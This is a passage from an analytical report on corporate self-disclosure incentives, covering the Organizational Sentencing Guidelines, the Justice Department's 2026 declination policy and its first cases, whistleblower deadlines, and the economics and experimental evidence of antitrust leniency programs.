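In *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2012), Jennifer Arlen drew on her earlier work on corporate liability to argue that the reductions were too small and too poorly structured to induce companies to report.

The worked example supports the complaint about size. If the finance director's company reports, the midpoint of its fine range is $30 million. If it stays silent, is caught and then cooperates, the midpoint is $48 million. Even if publicity did no harm, reporting would lower the expected fine only if the probability of detection were above 62.5%. For the company where only junior staff were involved, the midpoints are $2.5 million and $18 million, and the threshold is about 14%.

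Neither calculation includes the profit from the offense, which both companies must give up. A $20 million profit would raise the thresholds to about 74% and 59%, and a publicity cost would raise them further. Reporting under these rules also ends in a conviction, whereas a silent company risks one only if someone finds out.

Another problem is that the sentencing formula ties the discount to blame, whereas in the economic models, offenses that are harder to detect need larger discounts. A fraud that a finance director helps to run is probably harder to uncover than one by junior sales staff, because the director can influence what the auditors see. But the director's company gets the smaller proportional reduction.

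The floor at 0 also gives a company little reason to look harder for offenses. Suppose the company with the junior offenders has an effective compliance program that misses the fraud. If the government finds it and the company cooperates, the score is 5 minus 3 minus 2, or 0, and the range is $1–4 million. If the program had caught the fraud and the company had reported it, the score would be −3 and the range would be the same, although a judge may consider the lower score when choosing a fine within it. The company that reports is certain to pay, whereas the one that missed the fraud pays only if the government finds it. Once a company knows of an offense, it does have a reason to report, because it could lose the 3 points for its compliance program by staying silent.

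John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, objects to corporate credit. In *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (2020), he argues that the United States does too little to enforce the law against large companies and their executives. Prosecutors rely heavily on internal investigations by lawyers whom the company hires and pays, and then give it credit for the results. On this view, a more generous discount would mostly lower companies' settlements and leave senior people unpunished.

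The cooperation rule partly answers Coffee's concern, since a company normally has to supply enough information to identify the individuals responsible. However, a company can still get full credit if it tried but its staff refused to cooperate, and a judge may struggle to tell how hard it tried. The 2025 figures also fit his concern, because all the credit for conduct after the offense went to companies that had not come forward first.

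The two criticisms conflict less than they seem to. Arlen's is about the gap between the penalties for a company that reports and one that doesn't, and Coffee's is about how much companies pay overall. Raising the penalty for companies that don't report would widen the gap without lowering any fines. Removing the 2 points for cooperating after being caught would do the same, though companies might then help investigators less. In the example, it would lower the threshold for the finance director's company from 62.5% to about 56%, because a company that didn't report and was caught could earn only the 1 point for accepting responsibility.

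Giving a smaller discount to companies whose leaders took part in the misconduct can also be defended. In the model by Admati and her coauthors, generous leniency increases misconduct that the company plans for profit. A fraud approved by a finance director is closer to that case than a junior employee's bribe is.

### A template for later policies

Defenders of the Guidelines point to their influence on companies that are never sentenced. The Commission's thirty-year review lists incentives for organizations to police themselves, and guidance on what an effective compliance program contains, among the Guidelines' main innovations. According to LRN's *New USSC report marks 30 years of organizational sentencing guidelines*, the review concludes that this effect on compliance matters more than the number of convictions or the billions in fines. LRN sells compliance services and has an interest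 in that conclusion, and nobody can count the crimes that better programs prevented. But the Guidelines could still shape compliance departments at thousands of companies, even though courts apply them to only a few dozen a year.

Its influence on prosecutors is easier to trace. The Justice Department's test for a voluntary disclosure closely follows the 1991 timing conditions. The department also starts from the Commission's sentencing range, but it offers a much larger discount and the possibility of avoiding a conviction. If the range is $20–40 million, a company that reports but does not earn a declination pays between $5 million and $10 million after the usual 50% to 75% off the bottom of the range. Companies that earn a declination largely bypass the fine calculation.

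## Justice Department declinations for companies that come forward

The Justice Department first offered these terms only for bribery of foreign officials, which the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) forbids. Its Criminal Division started a pilot program for these cases in 2016, and the department traces its current policy to that year. The early terms were less generous than today's. Under a version reproduced in the department's *FCPA Enforcement Plan and Guidance*, a company that reported itself but still faced a criminal case could expect a fine 50% below the bottom of the sentencing range, unless it was a repeat offender.

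### From foreign bribery to nearly every corporate crime

In 2022 Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, ordered every part of the department that prosecutes corporate crime to publish its own disclosure policy. According to Covington's *DOJ's Criminal Division Sweetens the Pot for Companies* (2023), she offered leniency to companies that came forward and warned of harsher treatment for those that stayed silent, especially repeat offenders.

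The order produced many policies with different terms. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Declines Prosecution*, the National Security Division presumed that a company that disclosed export control or sanctions violations would get a non-prosecution agreement, but prosecutors could also decline the case. The Criminal Division offered more in its May 2025 revision, which promised to decline prosecution of any company that met its conditions. Previously, the division had only presumed that it would decline.

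That promise covered only the Criminal Division. *The Risks of Rushing In* (Buchanan, Olshan and colleagues, 2025), a critique by practicing lawyers, pointed out that the policy did not bind the 93 US Attorneys' Offices, which bring far more corporate prosecutions than the department's headquarters does. A company could report under one set of terms and then face prosecutors who applied another.

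The department-wide policy of March 2026 removes most of that risk. Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that a good-faith report to one part of the department now counts even if another part takes over the investigation. Prosecutors must also tell a company as soon as practicable whether its report qualifies.

The new department-wide policy made some offers less generous. The Manhattan federal prosecutors' program, which let a company that reported fraud avoid forfeiture as well as fines, began on 24 February 2026 and appears to have lasted two weeks before the new policy replaced it. Mondaq's *DOJ's New Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy Creates a Uniform Approach* notes that the Manhattan program also defined aggravating circumstances much more narrowly.

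### What each part of the policy is worth

The finance director's company in the sentencing example had a base fine of $20 million. Its fine depends on which of the policy's three parts applies. Suppose it also made a $20 million profit, which it must give up in every case. The last column shows how likely detection has to be before reporting costs less on average than staying silent. The calculation leaves out publicity costs and assumes that a silent company, once caught, cooperates fully and gets the largest discount available under Part III.

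| What the company does | Part | Bottom of the range | Fine | Reporting pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in time, no aggravating circumstances | I | – | None | 56% |
| Reports in time, aggravating circumstances | II | $20 million | $5–10 million | 69–83% |
| Reports in good faith but fails a condition | II | $32 million | $8–16 million | 78–100% |
| Stays silent, is caught, cooperates fully | III | $32 million | $16–32 million | – |

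A declination lowers the threshold from the 74% that applied under the sentencing rules alone, but it is still high because the company is certain to give up $20 million. If the same fraud had earned the company only $2 million and cost its victims far more, the threshold would be 11%. The offer is therefore most attractive for offenses that brought in little money. If prosecutors gave a company that stayed silent no discount from the bottom of the range, the threshold in the first row would fall to 38%.

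The 2026 policy also weakened the incentive to report for a company that is unsure whether its disclosure will qualify. The 2025 version fixed the Part II discount at 75%, so this company would have been fined $8 million after a near-miss disclosure, and at least $16 million if it had stayed silent and cooperated later. The new discount ranges from 50% to 75%, so the fine could be $16 million in either case. A company that reported could still count on an NPA with no outside monitor. If it stayed silent and cooperated later, it would fall under Part III, where prosecutors decide the form and length of the settlement and whether to impose a monitor.

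Prosecutors can refuse a Part I declination because of aggravating circumstances, which are the nature and seriousness of the offense, how egregious or widespread it was within the company, how much harm it did, and the company's criminal record. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the 2023 version listed more specific examples, including a significant profit and the involvement of executive management. Both would have counted against the finance director's company. The later versions dropped those examples, so the company now has a better chance of a declination, but prosecutors could still call its fraud egregious.

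The rule on companies' criminal records became stricter in 2026. A criminal case within the past five years now counts as an aggravating circumstance, and Paul Weiss notes that an older case can also count if it involved similar misconduct. Prosecutors may still recommend a declination after weighing the aggravating circumstances against the company's report, cooperation and remediation.

### When a disclosure counts as voluntary

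A disclosure counts as voluntary only if it is prompt, comes before any imminent threat of exposure, and reveals misconduct that the Justice Department did not already know about and that the company had no duty to report. Becker's Hospital Review's *New DOJ policy tested for 1st time in healthcare* adds that the company must report in good faith to the appropriate part of the department.

Summaries of the 2026 policy differ on whether a duty to report to another agency also disqualifies a company. According to Becker's Hospital Review, any existing legal obligation to report disqualifies a company, while Mayer Brown's *DOJ And HHS-OIG Announce Coordinated Self-Disclosure Policy For Criminal Health Care Fraud* (2026) describes only an obligation to tell the Justice Department, as in 2025. Under the broader reading, AI developers with reporting duties under state law could be disqualified.

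Neither the Sentencing Guidelines nor the 2025 policy defines an imminent threat. Buchanan and colleagues argue that a company can rarely know whether some office of the department has already heard about the misconduct, especially when a whistleblower or another agency is involved. The company also has to prove that it reported promptly.

After making a qualifying report, a company must still cooperate fully, as the Department of Justice's 2025 policy defines it. The company starts with no cooperation credit and earns it step by step. It must tie facts to specific sources instead of giving a general account, preserve and hand over documents held abroad, translate them when asked, make employees available for interviews, and point prosecutors to evidence it does not hold. Prosecutors can ask the company to delay interviewing a witness they want to question first. The company doesn't have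 to give up the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice.

A company seeking a declination must also find out why the misconduct happened and keep proper business records, including messages sent on apps that delete them automatically. A large company may already have the staff for this work, but a small one may have to hire outside lawyers. The 2026 policy tells prosecutors to consider a company's size, sophistication and finances when they judge its cooperation. In 2025, a company that said it lacked money had to prove it.

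### The 120 days after a whistleblower's report

A company can lose its chance at a declination if an employee reports the misconduct to the department before the company does. That risk grew in August 2024, when the department launched a three-year program offering financial awards to people who report corporate crime. National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement* describes the program as still expanding.

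The department linked the two offers through a 120-day period. An employee who first reports to a supervisor, the audit committee or the company's chief legal or compliance officer has 120 days to take the same information to the government, and taking part in the company's own process can increase the award. Under the 2025 policy, the company had 120 days from the same internal report to disclose the misconduct. If it did, it could still earn a declination even if the employee had reached the department first.

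Suppose an engineer tells the compliance officer about false export documents on 1 March and goes to the Justice Department on 1 April. The company can still qualify if it reports by 29 June. If the engineer had skipped the compliance officer, the exception would not apply, and the company's report would be a near-miss disclosure at best. A company therefore has a reason to run an internal reporting channel that employees trust.

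Under the 2026 policy, the company must report as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days at the latest, so it can no longer safely wait until day 119 to see whether the engineer goes to the government.

Buchanan and colleagues call this a trap. The period runs from the day the company receives the report, and at a large, decentralized company weeks may pass before the right lawyer hears of it. A company that hurries may give prosecutors incomplete or wrong facts, and prosecutors could treat the errors as a failure to cooperate or a sign of a weak compliance program. But the department encourages companies to report before they finish investigating, and two of the three companies that earned declinations in 2026 did so.

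### What a declination does not cover

The policy does not cover price-fixing or protect individuals. A company that reports only to a federal regulator, a state or local government, or a civil enforcement agency generally does not qualify for a declination, though prosecutors may count the report toward cooperation or remediation.

A declination also doesn't bind anyone outside the Justice Department, and large cases can involve many enforcers. Buchanan and colleagues cite the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, which in 2021 settled a case over its financing of a tuna fishing project in Mozambique. The settlement included three Justice Department offices, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, and Switzerland's financial regulator brought its own action.

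### Four resolutions in 2026

Balt, a French maker of medical devices, received the first declination under the department-wide policy on 19 March 2026, nine days after it took effect. According to Cadwalader's *DOJ Issues First Declination under New Department-Wide CEP in FCPA Matter* (2026), Balt paid more than $600,000 in bribes, disguised as consulting fees, to an employee of a French state hospital through a Belgian consultant between about 2017 and 2023. The bribes brought in about $1.68 million in sales and $1.21 million in profit.

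Balt's managers reported the bribes soon after discovering them. On 22 May 2023, while the company's internal investigation was still running, they told the Justice Department and France's financial crime prosecutors at the same time. According to DLA Piper's *US–French coordination in anti-corruption enforcement* (2026), the French prosecutors asked Balt to stop its investigation so they could start their own. One prosecutor said that "thanks to the element of surprise" they obtained data that would otherwise have been erased.

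Balt gave up about $1.2 million in the United States. In France it paid a fine of €1,765,493. The fine consisted of its profits from the French scheme and a related one at a private Belgian hospital, plus a punitive amount of €816,145, minus credit for the American payment. Balt must also pay up to €700,000 for three years of compliance supervision, which is partly why the Justice Department imposed no monitor of its own. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Resolves Foreign Bribery Investigation with Balt SAS* also reports that a grand jury indicted a former executive of Balt's American subsidiary and the consultant. Neither has been convicted.

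The violations at Bosch, the German engineering company, were larger and reflected worse on the company. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of its subsidiaries sent more than $70 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without a US license. The goods were made outside the United States, but American export rules cover some foreign products that depend on US technology. Bosch's trade compliance staff didn't understand those rules well enough to give accurate advice, and the company missed several chances to notice the problem when outside firms raised the same rules about their own products.

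The Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, published on 24 June 2026, credits Bosch with prompt disclosure but gives no date for it, so outsiders can't tell how long Bosch knew before it reported. Prosecutors found no aggravating circumstances, although the sales lasted four years and went to a company under US trade restrictions. Bosch gave up its pre-tax profit of $11,430,098 and paid the Commerce Department a fine of $36,184,680, with part of the first payment counted toward the second. Paul Hastings' *DOJ's National Security Division Issues Its First Corporate Declination* notes that a company in Bosch's position could presume only a non-prosecution agreement under the division's old policy.

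A change of ownership was central to the third case. Campus Eye Management handled billing for an optometry practice and a surgery center in New Jersey. Its founder sold a majority stake to private equity investors in December 2021 and stayed on as a manager. In an indictment announced on 29 July 2026, prosecutors allege that from at least 2015 to March 2023 he billed Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, for unnecessary eye tests and paid doctors for referring patients. Mondaq's *DOJ's First Healthcare Fraud Declination Under The New Corporate Enforcement Policy* reports that he used the Medicare income to market the business to investors.

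Campus Eye dismissed its founder in 2023. He at first defeated an attempt by the investors' managers to remove him from the company's management, but they succeeded in August 2024, according to Mondaq's *First Health Care Declination*. Campus Eye reported the fraud to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute the company and charged the founder on the same day. The company agreed to pay $1 million to victims. That is roughly what Medicare paid, according to the indictment, though Sullivan & Cromwell cites more than $3.7 million from Medicare and other insurers. The alleged fraud had inflated the value of the business the investors bought, so they had much less reason to protect the founder than he had to protect himself.

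Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, reported too late for a declination. Between March 2018 and March 2022, its Russian subsidiary filled 11 orders for a Moscow factory that makes anti-aircraft missile systems and belongs to a company under US sanctions. Employees in Russia hid the customer's identity from Extreme's compliance staff.

A whistleblower told the company about part of this in April 2022, and the company investigated with outside lawyers. Several months later it received more allegations and reopened the investigation. In October an investigative journalist contacted the company with evidence that the employees might have acted deliberately, and the company reported to the Justice Department only days before the article appeared. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026),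 prosecutors judged the report too late because the company made it in anticipation of press coverage, but gave the company significant credit for investigating incomplete allegations in good faith.

On 27 October 2026, Extreme Networks received a non-prosecution agreement. It paid a fine of $487,860.92, forfeited the same amount, and paid $1,529,685 to the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. The sales at issue had brought in less than $500,000. The agreement lasts three years, although the policy calls for a term of less than three years.

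The delay cost Extreme Networks little money. If an earlier report had earned it a declination and nothing else had changed, the company would have avoided the $487,861 fine and the obligations of the NPA. It would still have faced the forfeiture, the sanctions penalty, and the work of producing nearly 400,000 documents. A company that notices this might wait to see whether the authorities contact it before reporting.

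### One report for two health agencies

Health care companies that commit fraud can face criminal charges, civil lawsuits and exclusion from federal programs for the same conduct. The Justice Department and the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services each have a disclosure program, and until October 2026 companies had to decide whether to report to each separately. Under a joint policy of 15 October, a qualifying report to the Justice Department's health care fraud prosecutors earns the benefits of both programs.

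The arrangement works in only one direction. National Law Review's *A More Unified Path to Self-Disclosure* warns that a company that reports only to the inspector general and later realizes its conduct may have been criminal could lose its chance of a declination. Payments for referrals, for example, can be a crime, a civil violation or both, so the company has to judge how serious the offense is before it knows all the facts. The inspector general also wants a completed internal investigation with findings, whereas the Justice Department prefers companies to report before the investigation ends.

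The joint policy does not cover the False Claims Act, the civil law the government uses to recover money it paid on false claims. Legal 500's *DOJ, HHS-OIG Streamline Healthcare Fraud Self-Disclosures, But Leave Civil FCA Exposure Unaddressed* (2026) considers this a serious gap, because civil liability can be very large. Appel's *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations* (2026) reports that under a separate pilot, health care companies that voluntarily disclose civil violations of the Act may pay less than half the usual fines.

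### Whether disclosure pays

All four companies avoided conviction, but all except perhaps Campus Eye paid more than the gains the Justice Department required them to give up. The table totals the payments that authorities have announced.

| Company | Gain from the misconduct | Paid to or through the Justice Department | Paid to other authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balt | $1.21 million profit in the US case | About $1.2 million | €1.77 million in France, plus up to €0.7 million for supervision |
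| Bosch | $11.4 million profit | $11.4 million | $36.2 million, minus a credit |
| Campus Eye | Insurers paid over $3.7 million | $1 million to victims | None announced |
| Extreme Networks | Under $0.5 million in sales | $0.98 million | $1.53 million |

Bosch received a declination but still paid more than three times its profit in total, because the Commerce Department set its own fine. R in the reporting condition therefore has to include every authority's penalty. Admati and colleagues cite an estimate that one in three frauds at large public companies is detected. If directors in Bosch's position had assumed those odds, silence would have cost more on average than reporting only if the total penalty after being caught exceeded about $109 million.

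Publicity costs come on top, because all four of these companies now appear by name in government press releases.

Comparing companies that reported with companies that were caught can overstate the benefit of disclosure. DLA Piper compares Balt with Millicom, which did not come forward and whose senior managers were involved. Millicom paid a criminal penalty of $60 million, more than its profit from the misconduct, while Balt's punitive fine was about 40% of its profit. The cases also differ in size and in who took part, so reporting can't explain the whole gap.

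Published settlements would overstate the savings from reporting even if the offenses were identical, because they leave out companies that stayed silent and were never caught. Suppose 100 companies discover the same kind of fraud. Ten report it and pay $5 million each. The other 90 stay silent, and the government catches 18 of them, which pay $16 million each. A researcher who collects the published settlements sees 28 companies and concludes that reporting saves $11 million. But the 90 silent companies paid an average of only $3.2 million, because 72 of them paid nothing, so reporting cost a company $1.8 million more on average. The researcher cannot correct for this because nobody outside those 72 companies knows about their fraud.

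Other distortions run the opposite way. Companies may be more likely to report when the evidence against them is strong or they are close to being exposed, as Extreme Networks was, and their penalties may then look high for companies that came forward. Prosecutors can also drop a case outside the policy without announcing it, which might benefit companies with weak cases against them. Published settlements therefore can't establish whether disclosure leaves companies better off on average. That depends on the probability of detection, which the settlements don't show.

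### Discretion and trust

The department argues that the policy makes outcomes predictable for companies and that early reports let prosecutors pursue culpable people quickly. When Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche announced the policy, he said that well-intentioned businesses "will be rewarded" if they disclose, cooperate and fix the problem. The Balt case supports the argument for early reports, since the French prosecutors obtained evidence that might have been lost if the report had come later. Cadwalader concluded from the same case that the department will offer a declination, as promised, when a company meets the standard.

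Critics doubt that companies can predict whether they will qualify for a declination. "Egregious" and "severe" leave much to the individual prosecutor, and a lawyer quoted by The Washington Times (2026) noted that US Attorneys' Offices still decide whether a report was voluntary and how well the company cooperated. He thought some offices might try to become known as friendlier places to disclose. The Bosch decision suggests that prosecutors are currently interpreting "aggravating" leniently. That decision doesn't bind other prosecutors, but the requirement to explain cooperation credit in each settlement should make later decisions easier to compare.

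Low odds of detection are harder for the department to counter, because it lowered some of them itself. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in foreign bribery enforcement, and guidelines issued that June narrowed the focus to matters such as drug cartels and harm to American companies. Buchanan and colleagues also describe deep staff cuts at the department. According to DLA Piper, prosecutors dropped many investigations in 2025, and it is unclear whether they would start a case like Balt's today. These changes would have lowered the expected penalty for a company that concealed a bribe in 2024.

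DLA Piper nevertheless thinks the overall risk of detection has not changed, because European authorities could fill the gap and pass evidence to the United States, and because whistleblowers have more to gain. The Justice Department's fraud division also listed foreign corruption among its priorities in a directive of 1 October 2026.

Companies also have to trust prosecutors who are not yet in office. Balt waited 34 months between its report and its declination, and Extreme Networks waited four years for its non-prosecution agreement. Prosecutors judged both companies under a policy that did not exist when the companies reported. Bosch also benefited when a more generous rule replaced an older one. At the same pace, a company that reports in November 2026 would learn the outcome between September 2029 and late 2030, under a new president whose Justice Department could rewrite the policy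 again.

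## Antitrust leniency and the race to report first

A company that considers asking for a declination is often the only party that knows about its crime. In a cartel, where competitors secretly fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, every member knows about the crime and holds evidence that could convict the others. US antitrust enforcers use this by offering full immunity to only the first member of each cartel to report it. The rest face fines of up to $100 million per company, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more, and their managers can go to prison for up to ten years.

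Enforcers have to pay investigators to create a risk that a cartel will be discovered, while the risk that one of its members will confess costs them one waived fine per cartel.

### From a weak offer to an automatic one

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division started the first program of this kind in 1978. Prosecutors decided case by case whether to grant immunity, and companies could apply only before an investigation had begun. About one company a year applied.

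In 1993 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division made immunity automatic for a company that reported before any investigation and met the conditions. It also allowed companies to apply after an investigation had started and extended the immunity to directors, officers and employees who cooperated. It added a separate policy for individuals in 1994. Scott Hammond, a senior official in the division, said in 2001 that applications had risen more than tenfold. He also said that the program had led to more prosecutions over the previous five years than all the division's search warrants, secret recordings and informants combined.

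The current terms are in the Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors. There are two routes for companies.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Before the division opens an investigation | When a company doesn't qualify for Type A, including after an investigation opens |
| What the division may already have | No information about the cartel from any other source | Some information, but not enough evidence for a likely conviction of the applicant |
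| Number of companies | Only one can qualify | Only the first to qualify, and only if immunity would not be unfair to others |
| Current staff who cooperate | Protected from prosecution | The division may protect them but doesn't have to |

Under both routes, the company must report promptly after discovering the cartel, confess as a company, cooperate throughout and do its best to compensate victims. It must not have forced others to join the cartel or clearly been its leader or originator.

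The protection for staff gives executives a reason to support disclosure that other programs lack. An executive who fixed prices can avoid prison through her company's Type A application, unlike one who approved bribes. This is a large concession, because the division regards prison and other penalties for individuals as the most effective deterrent to antitrust crimes. She can also apply for leniency alone before the company does, in which case the company loses its chance at Type A.

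An applicant can ask for a "marker", which holds its place in line while it gathers evidence. The company must give its name, the general nature of the conduct, and enough detail about the product or industry for the division to check that nobody else has applied. While it holds the marker, no other member of the cartel can get one. It then receives a conditional leniency letter and, usually after any prosecutions have ended, a final one.

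A company that fails to qualify for leniency cannot get a declination instead. A buyer that finds an antitrust crime in a company it is acquiring must report it before the deal closes, whereas for other corporate crimes it has until about 180 days afterward.

The Department of Justice's Antitrust Division revised its leniency policy in April 2022, the first changes since 1993 according to Price and Burnham's *Antitrust Division Updates* (2022). The department's *Leniency Policy* (2022) made prompt reporting a condition of leniency and required applicants to improve their compliance programs and do more to repair the harm. An article on JD Supra presents the revision as an attempt to revive a program that fewer companies were using.

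Like the Justice Department's rule for other corporate crimes, this condition discourages companies from waiting until exposure looks likely. But it can also leave a company that hesitated too long with no reason to report. If a company's lawyers find evidence of a cartel and its directors spend a year arguing about it, immunity may no longer be available, and staying silent becomes more attractive.

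The European Union introduced its leniency program in 1996 (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023, *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust*). It originally promised to cut the first reporting company's fine by at least 75%, and since 2002 it has offered full immunity. Companies that report later can still get a discount if they add significant evidence: 30% to 50% for the next one, 20% to 30% for the one after that, and up to 20% for the rest. The European Commission can fine companies but cannot imprison their managers, although some member states can.

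### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms have fixed prices, and each faces a fine F of $100 million if convicted. The chance p that the government finds out by itself is only 5%. Each firm must also guess the chance q that its partner will report. Silence therefore costs a firm, on average,

qF + (1 − q)pF

while being first costs no fine at all. If q is zero, silence costs $5 million. If q is 10%, it costs $14.5 million, and if q is 50%, it costs $52.5 million. The fear of a partner does the work that the government's own investigators would otherwise have to do.

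Publicity costs make reporting harder to justify, just as they do when there is only one offender. Suppose the firm loses $30 million once the matter becomes public, no matter who reports it.

| Chance that the partner reports (q) | Chance that the cartel comes to light if the firm stays silent | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | $6.5 million | $30 million |
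| 10% | 14.5% | $18.9 million | $30 million |
| 30% | 33.5% | $43.6 million | $30 million |
| 50% | 52.5% | $68.3 million | $30 million |

A firm that broke the law alone would stay silent at these odds, but a cartel member would report if it thought there was more than a 19% chance that its partner would. The threshold rises to 32% if both firms might report at the same time and each has an even chance of being first.

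Larger cartels are more fragile. If each partner independently has a 10% chance of reporting, a firm's risk of being reported is 10% with one partner and 41% with five.

### Trust between the firms

Cartels survive mainly because their members expect to keep making money, which the calculation so far leaves out. Suppose each firm expects to earn another $40 million from the cartel if neither reports. If both stay silent, each can expect $35 million after subtracting the $5 million average fine and ignoring publicity costs. If both report, each has an even chance of immunity.

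| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays silent | Gains $35 million | Loses $100 million |
| Firm reports | $0 | Loses $50 million on average |

Each firm wants to do whatever it is sure the other will do, whether that is reporting or staying silent. A firm does better by staying silent only if it is at least 59% sure that the other will too. That percentage is the extra loss from being betrayed ($50 million) divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from mutual silence ($35 million).

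| Change to the example | Minimum trust needed to stay silent |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Future cartel profits of $100 million | 34% |
| Future cartel profits of $10 million | 91% |
| Fine of $200 million, detection probability of 2.5% | 74% |
| No chance of detection by the government | 56% |

Firms that expect to deal with each other for many years have more to lose from ending the cartel, so they need less trust to keep it going. They probably also trust each other more, because each has seen the other keep its word. A firm that reports can also expect a price war, and perhaps retaliation in other markets where the two meet. A cartel becomes fragile when a new manager takes over, the partners quarrel, or falling demand removes the profits.

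If the government never finds anything, firms that trust each other strongly may both stay silent. But ordinary investigations can start a race to report, which leniency then speeds up. Suppose a raid on a related business raises the probability of detection to 50%. Staying silent together is now worth $40 million minus an average fine of $50 million, so each firm should report however much it trusts the other.

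Discounts for firms that confess later give enforcers more evidence but weaken the incentive to confess first. If a firm can still save 40% of its fine by confessing after its partner, as in Europe, it needs to be only 46% sure that its partner will stay silent, instead of 59%, to stay silent itself.

### How generous terms can make collusion cheaper

Discounts for reporting can encourage cartels and other profitable misconduct. *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 1999) showed that reduced fines give firms an incentive to break up a cartel but also lower the expected cost of joining one.

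Suppose the authority investigates 30% of cartels and wins 40% of those cases. If the fine is $100 million, a cartel member expects to pay $12 million. The authority then offers an 80% reduction to every member that confesses after an investigation opens. A member under investigation can confess and pay $20 million, or stay silent and expect to pay $40 million, so all of them confess. The authority now wins every case it opens, but a firm considering a cartel expects to pay only 30% of $20 million, or $6 million.

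Leniency also has benefits. Motta and Polo point out that confessions end the collusion, at least temporarily, and spare the authority a costly prosecution, so it can open new cases sooner. In the example, the authority would have to investigate twice as many cartels to restore the expected fine to $12 million.

Limiting immunity to the first firm to confess largely avoids the problem. In a two-firm cartel under investigation, each firm is better off confessing, whatever the other does. If its partner stays silent, confessing cuts its average fine from $40 million to nothing. If its partner confesses, confessing too cuts its fine from $100 million to an average of $50 million. Both therefore confess and pay an average of $50 million each, although they would have paid an average of $40 million each if both had stayed silent. The expected fine for joining the cartel rises from $12 million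 to $15 million. In a five-firm cartel, where four firms pay in full, the expected fine rises to $24 million.

Giancarlo Spagnolo, another economist, took the argument further in 2004. A cartel member that secretly undercuts the agreed price can report at the same moment and avoid the fine, so leniency makes cheating more profitable. Because partners know this, they have more reason to distrust each other from the start. In Spagnolo's model, a fine can still deter when the chance of detection is zero, because a partner might report, whereas in a single-offender model it would deter nobody. The same pattern appears in the last two rows of the trust table, where doubling the fine while halving the chance of detection makes a cartel harder to sustain, and removing detection altogether makes it only slightly easier.

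Spagnolo also identified leniency programs that cartels could exploit. If too many members receive large reductions, firms can profit by forming a cartel, reporting it and starting again. The repeated confessions would make the program look successful to an authority that judged it by the number of confessions.

### What a rise in confessions means

More confessions could mean that the authority is finding a larger share of existing cartels or that companies are forming more of them. The two can be told apart over time. Suppose ten cartels form every year and each lasts until the authority finds it. If the authority finds a tenth of all existing cartels each year, the number of cartels will settle at 100, with ten discoveries a year.

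| What leniency does | Discoveries in the first year | Discoveries in the long run | Cartels in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Doubles the rate of detection | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Doubles the rate of detection and cuts new cartels to 6 a year | 20 | 6 | 30 |
| Raises new cartels to 15 a year | 10 | 15 | 150 |

A successful program produces a burst of discoveries and then fewer than before. A program that encourages cartels produces a slow, lasting rise.

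*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Nathan Miller, 2009) derives predictions from a model of cartel behavior and tests them on every US indictment and criminal information (a charge filed without a grand jury) over 20 years. The results were consistent with the 1993 leniency reform having improved both detection and deterrence. This is the best direct evidence that the American program works, but it comes from one reform in one country, and other changes in enforcement during those years could have affected the results.

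The evidence for Europe is weaker. A study of the EU program by Steffen Brenner, also published in 2009, found no significant increase in deterrence after 1996. This may be because the original European offer was less generous and less certain than the American one. Brenner's data ended too soon to show much about the 2002 reform.

*The Effects of Global Leniency Programs on Margins and Mergers*, a 2019 study by Ailin Dong, Massimo Massa and Alminas Žaldokas, examined companies' profits instead of relying on discovered cartels. It compared companies in dozens of countries that adopted leniency laws at different times. Gross margins fell after a country adopted such a law, as expected if some cartels ended or never formed. Mergers also increased, perhaps because some firms that could no longer agree on prices bought each other instead, so customers may have gained less than the number of broken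 cartels would suggest.

### Cartels in the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, researchers can count every cartel, including those nobody reports. The subjects are students playing for modest sums, so the results are better evidence of how leniency works than of how large its effects are in real markets.

Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, put students at the University of Amsterdam into 52 groups of three. In each of at least 20 rounds, every student chose a price between 101 and 110, and those with the lowest price shared the profit. In some sessions, a group could first discuss prices if all three members agreed. Groups that did so faced a 15% chance of detection per round and a fine of 10% of that round's revenue. With leniency, the first to report paid no fine, the second paid half, and the third paid in full.

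In Hinloopen and Soetevent's experiment with students, groups of three formed cartels 47% of the time when there were no fines, 27% with fines alone, and 13% with fines and leniency. Prices rose above the competitive level in 50% of rounds with fines alone and in 16% with leniency. Individual students were about as willing to form a cartel with leniency as without it, but one member more often refused while the other two agreed, which blocked the cartel.

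They also concluded that cartels formed under leniency were less successful than other cartels at keeping prices high. This difference was not statistically significant, so the result is less certain than the fall in the number of cartels.

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger experiment, in which 390 students in Stockholm and Rome played in pairs. Subjects could undercut the agreed price and report the cartel before their partner found out, as a real company can. The competitive price was 3 and the most profitable joint price was 9. Cartels had a 10% chance of being detected each round, and the fine was 200 points, twice the profit from a round at the competitive price. In one version, a subject who reported alone also collected the partner's fine as a reward.

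| | No antitrust law | Fines only | Fines and leniency | Fines and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time that pairs were in a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Share of those who undercut the agreed price and secretly reported | – | 0.2% | 70% | 91% |
| Average price | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

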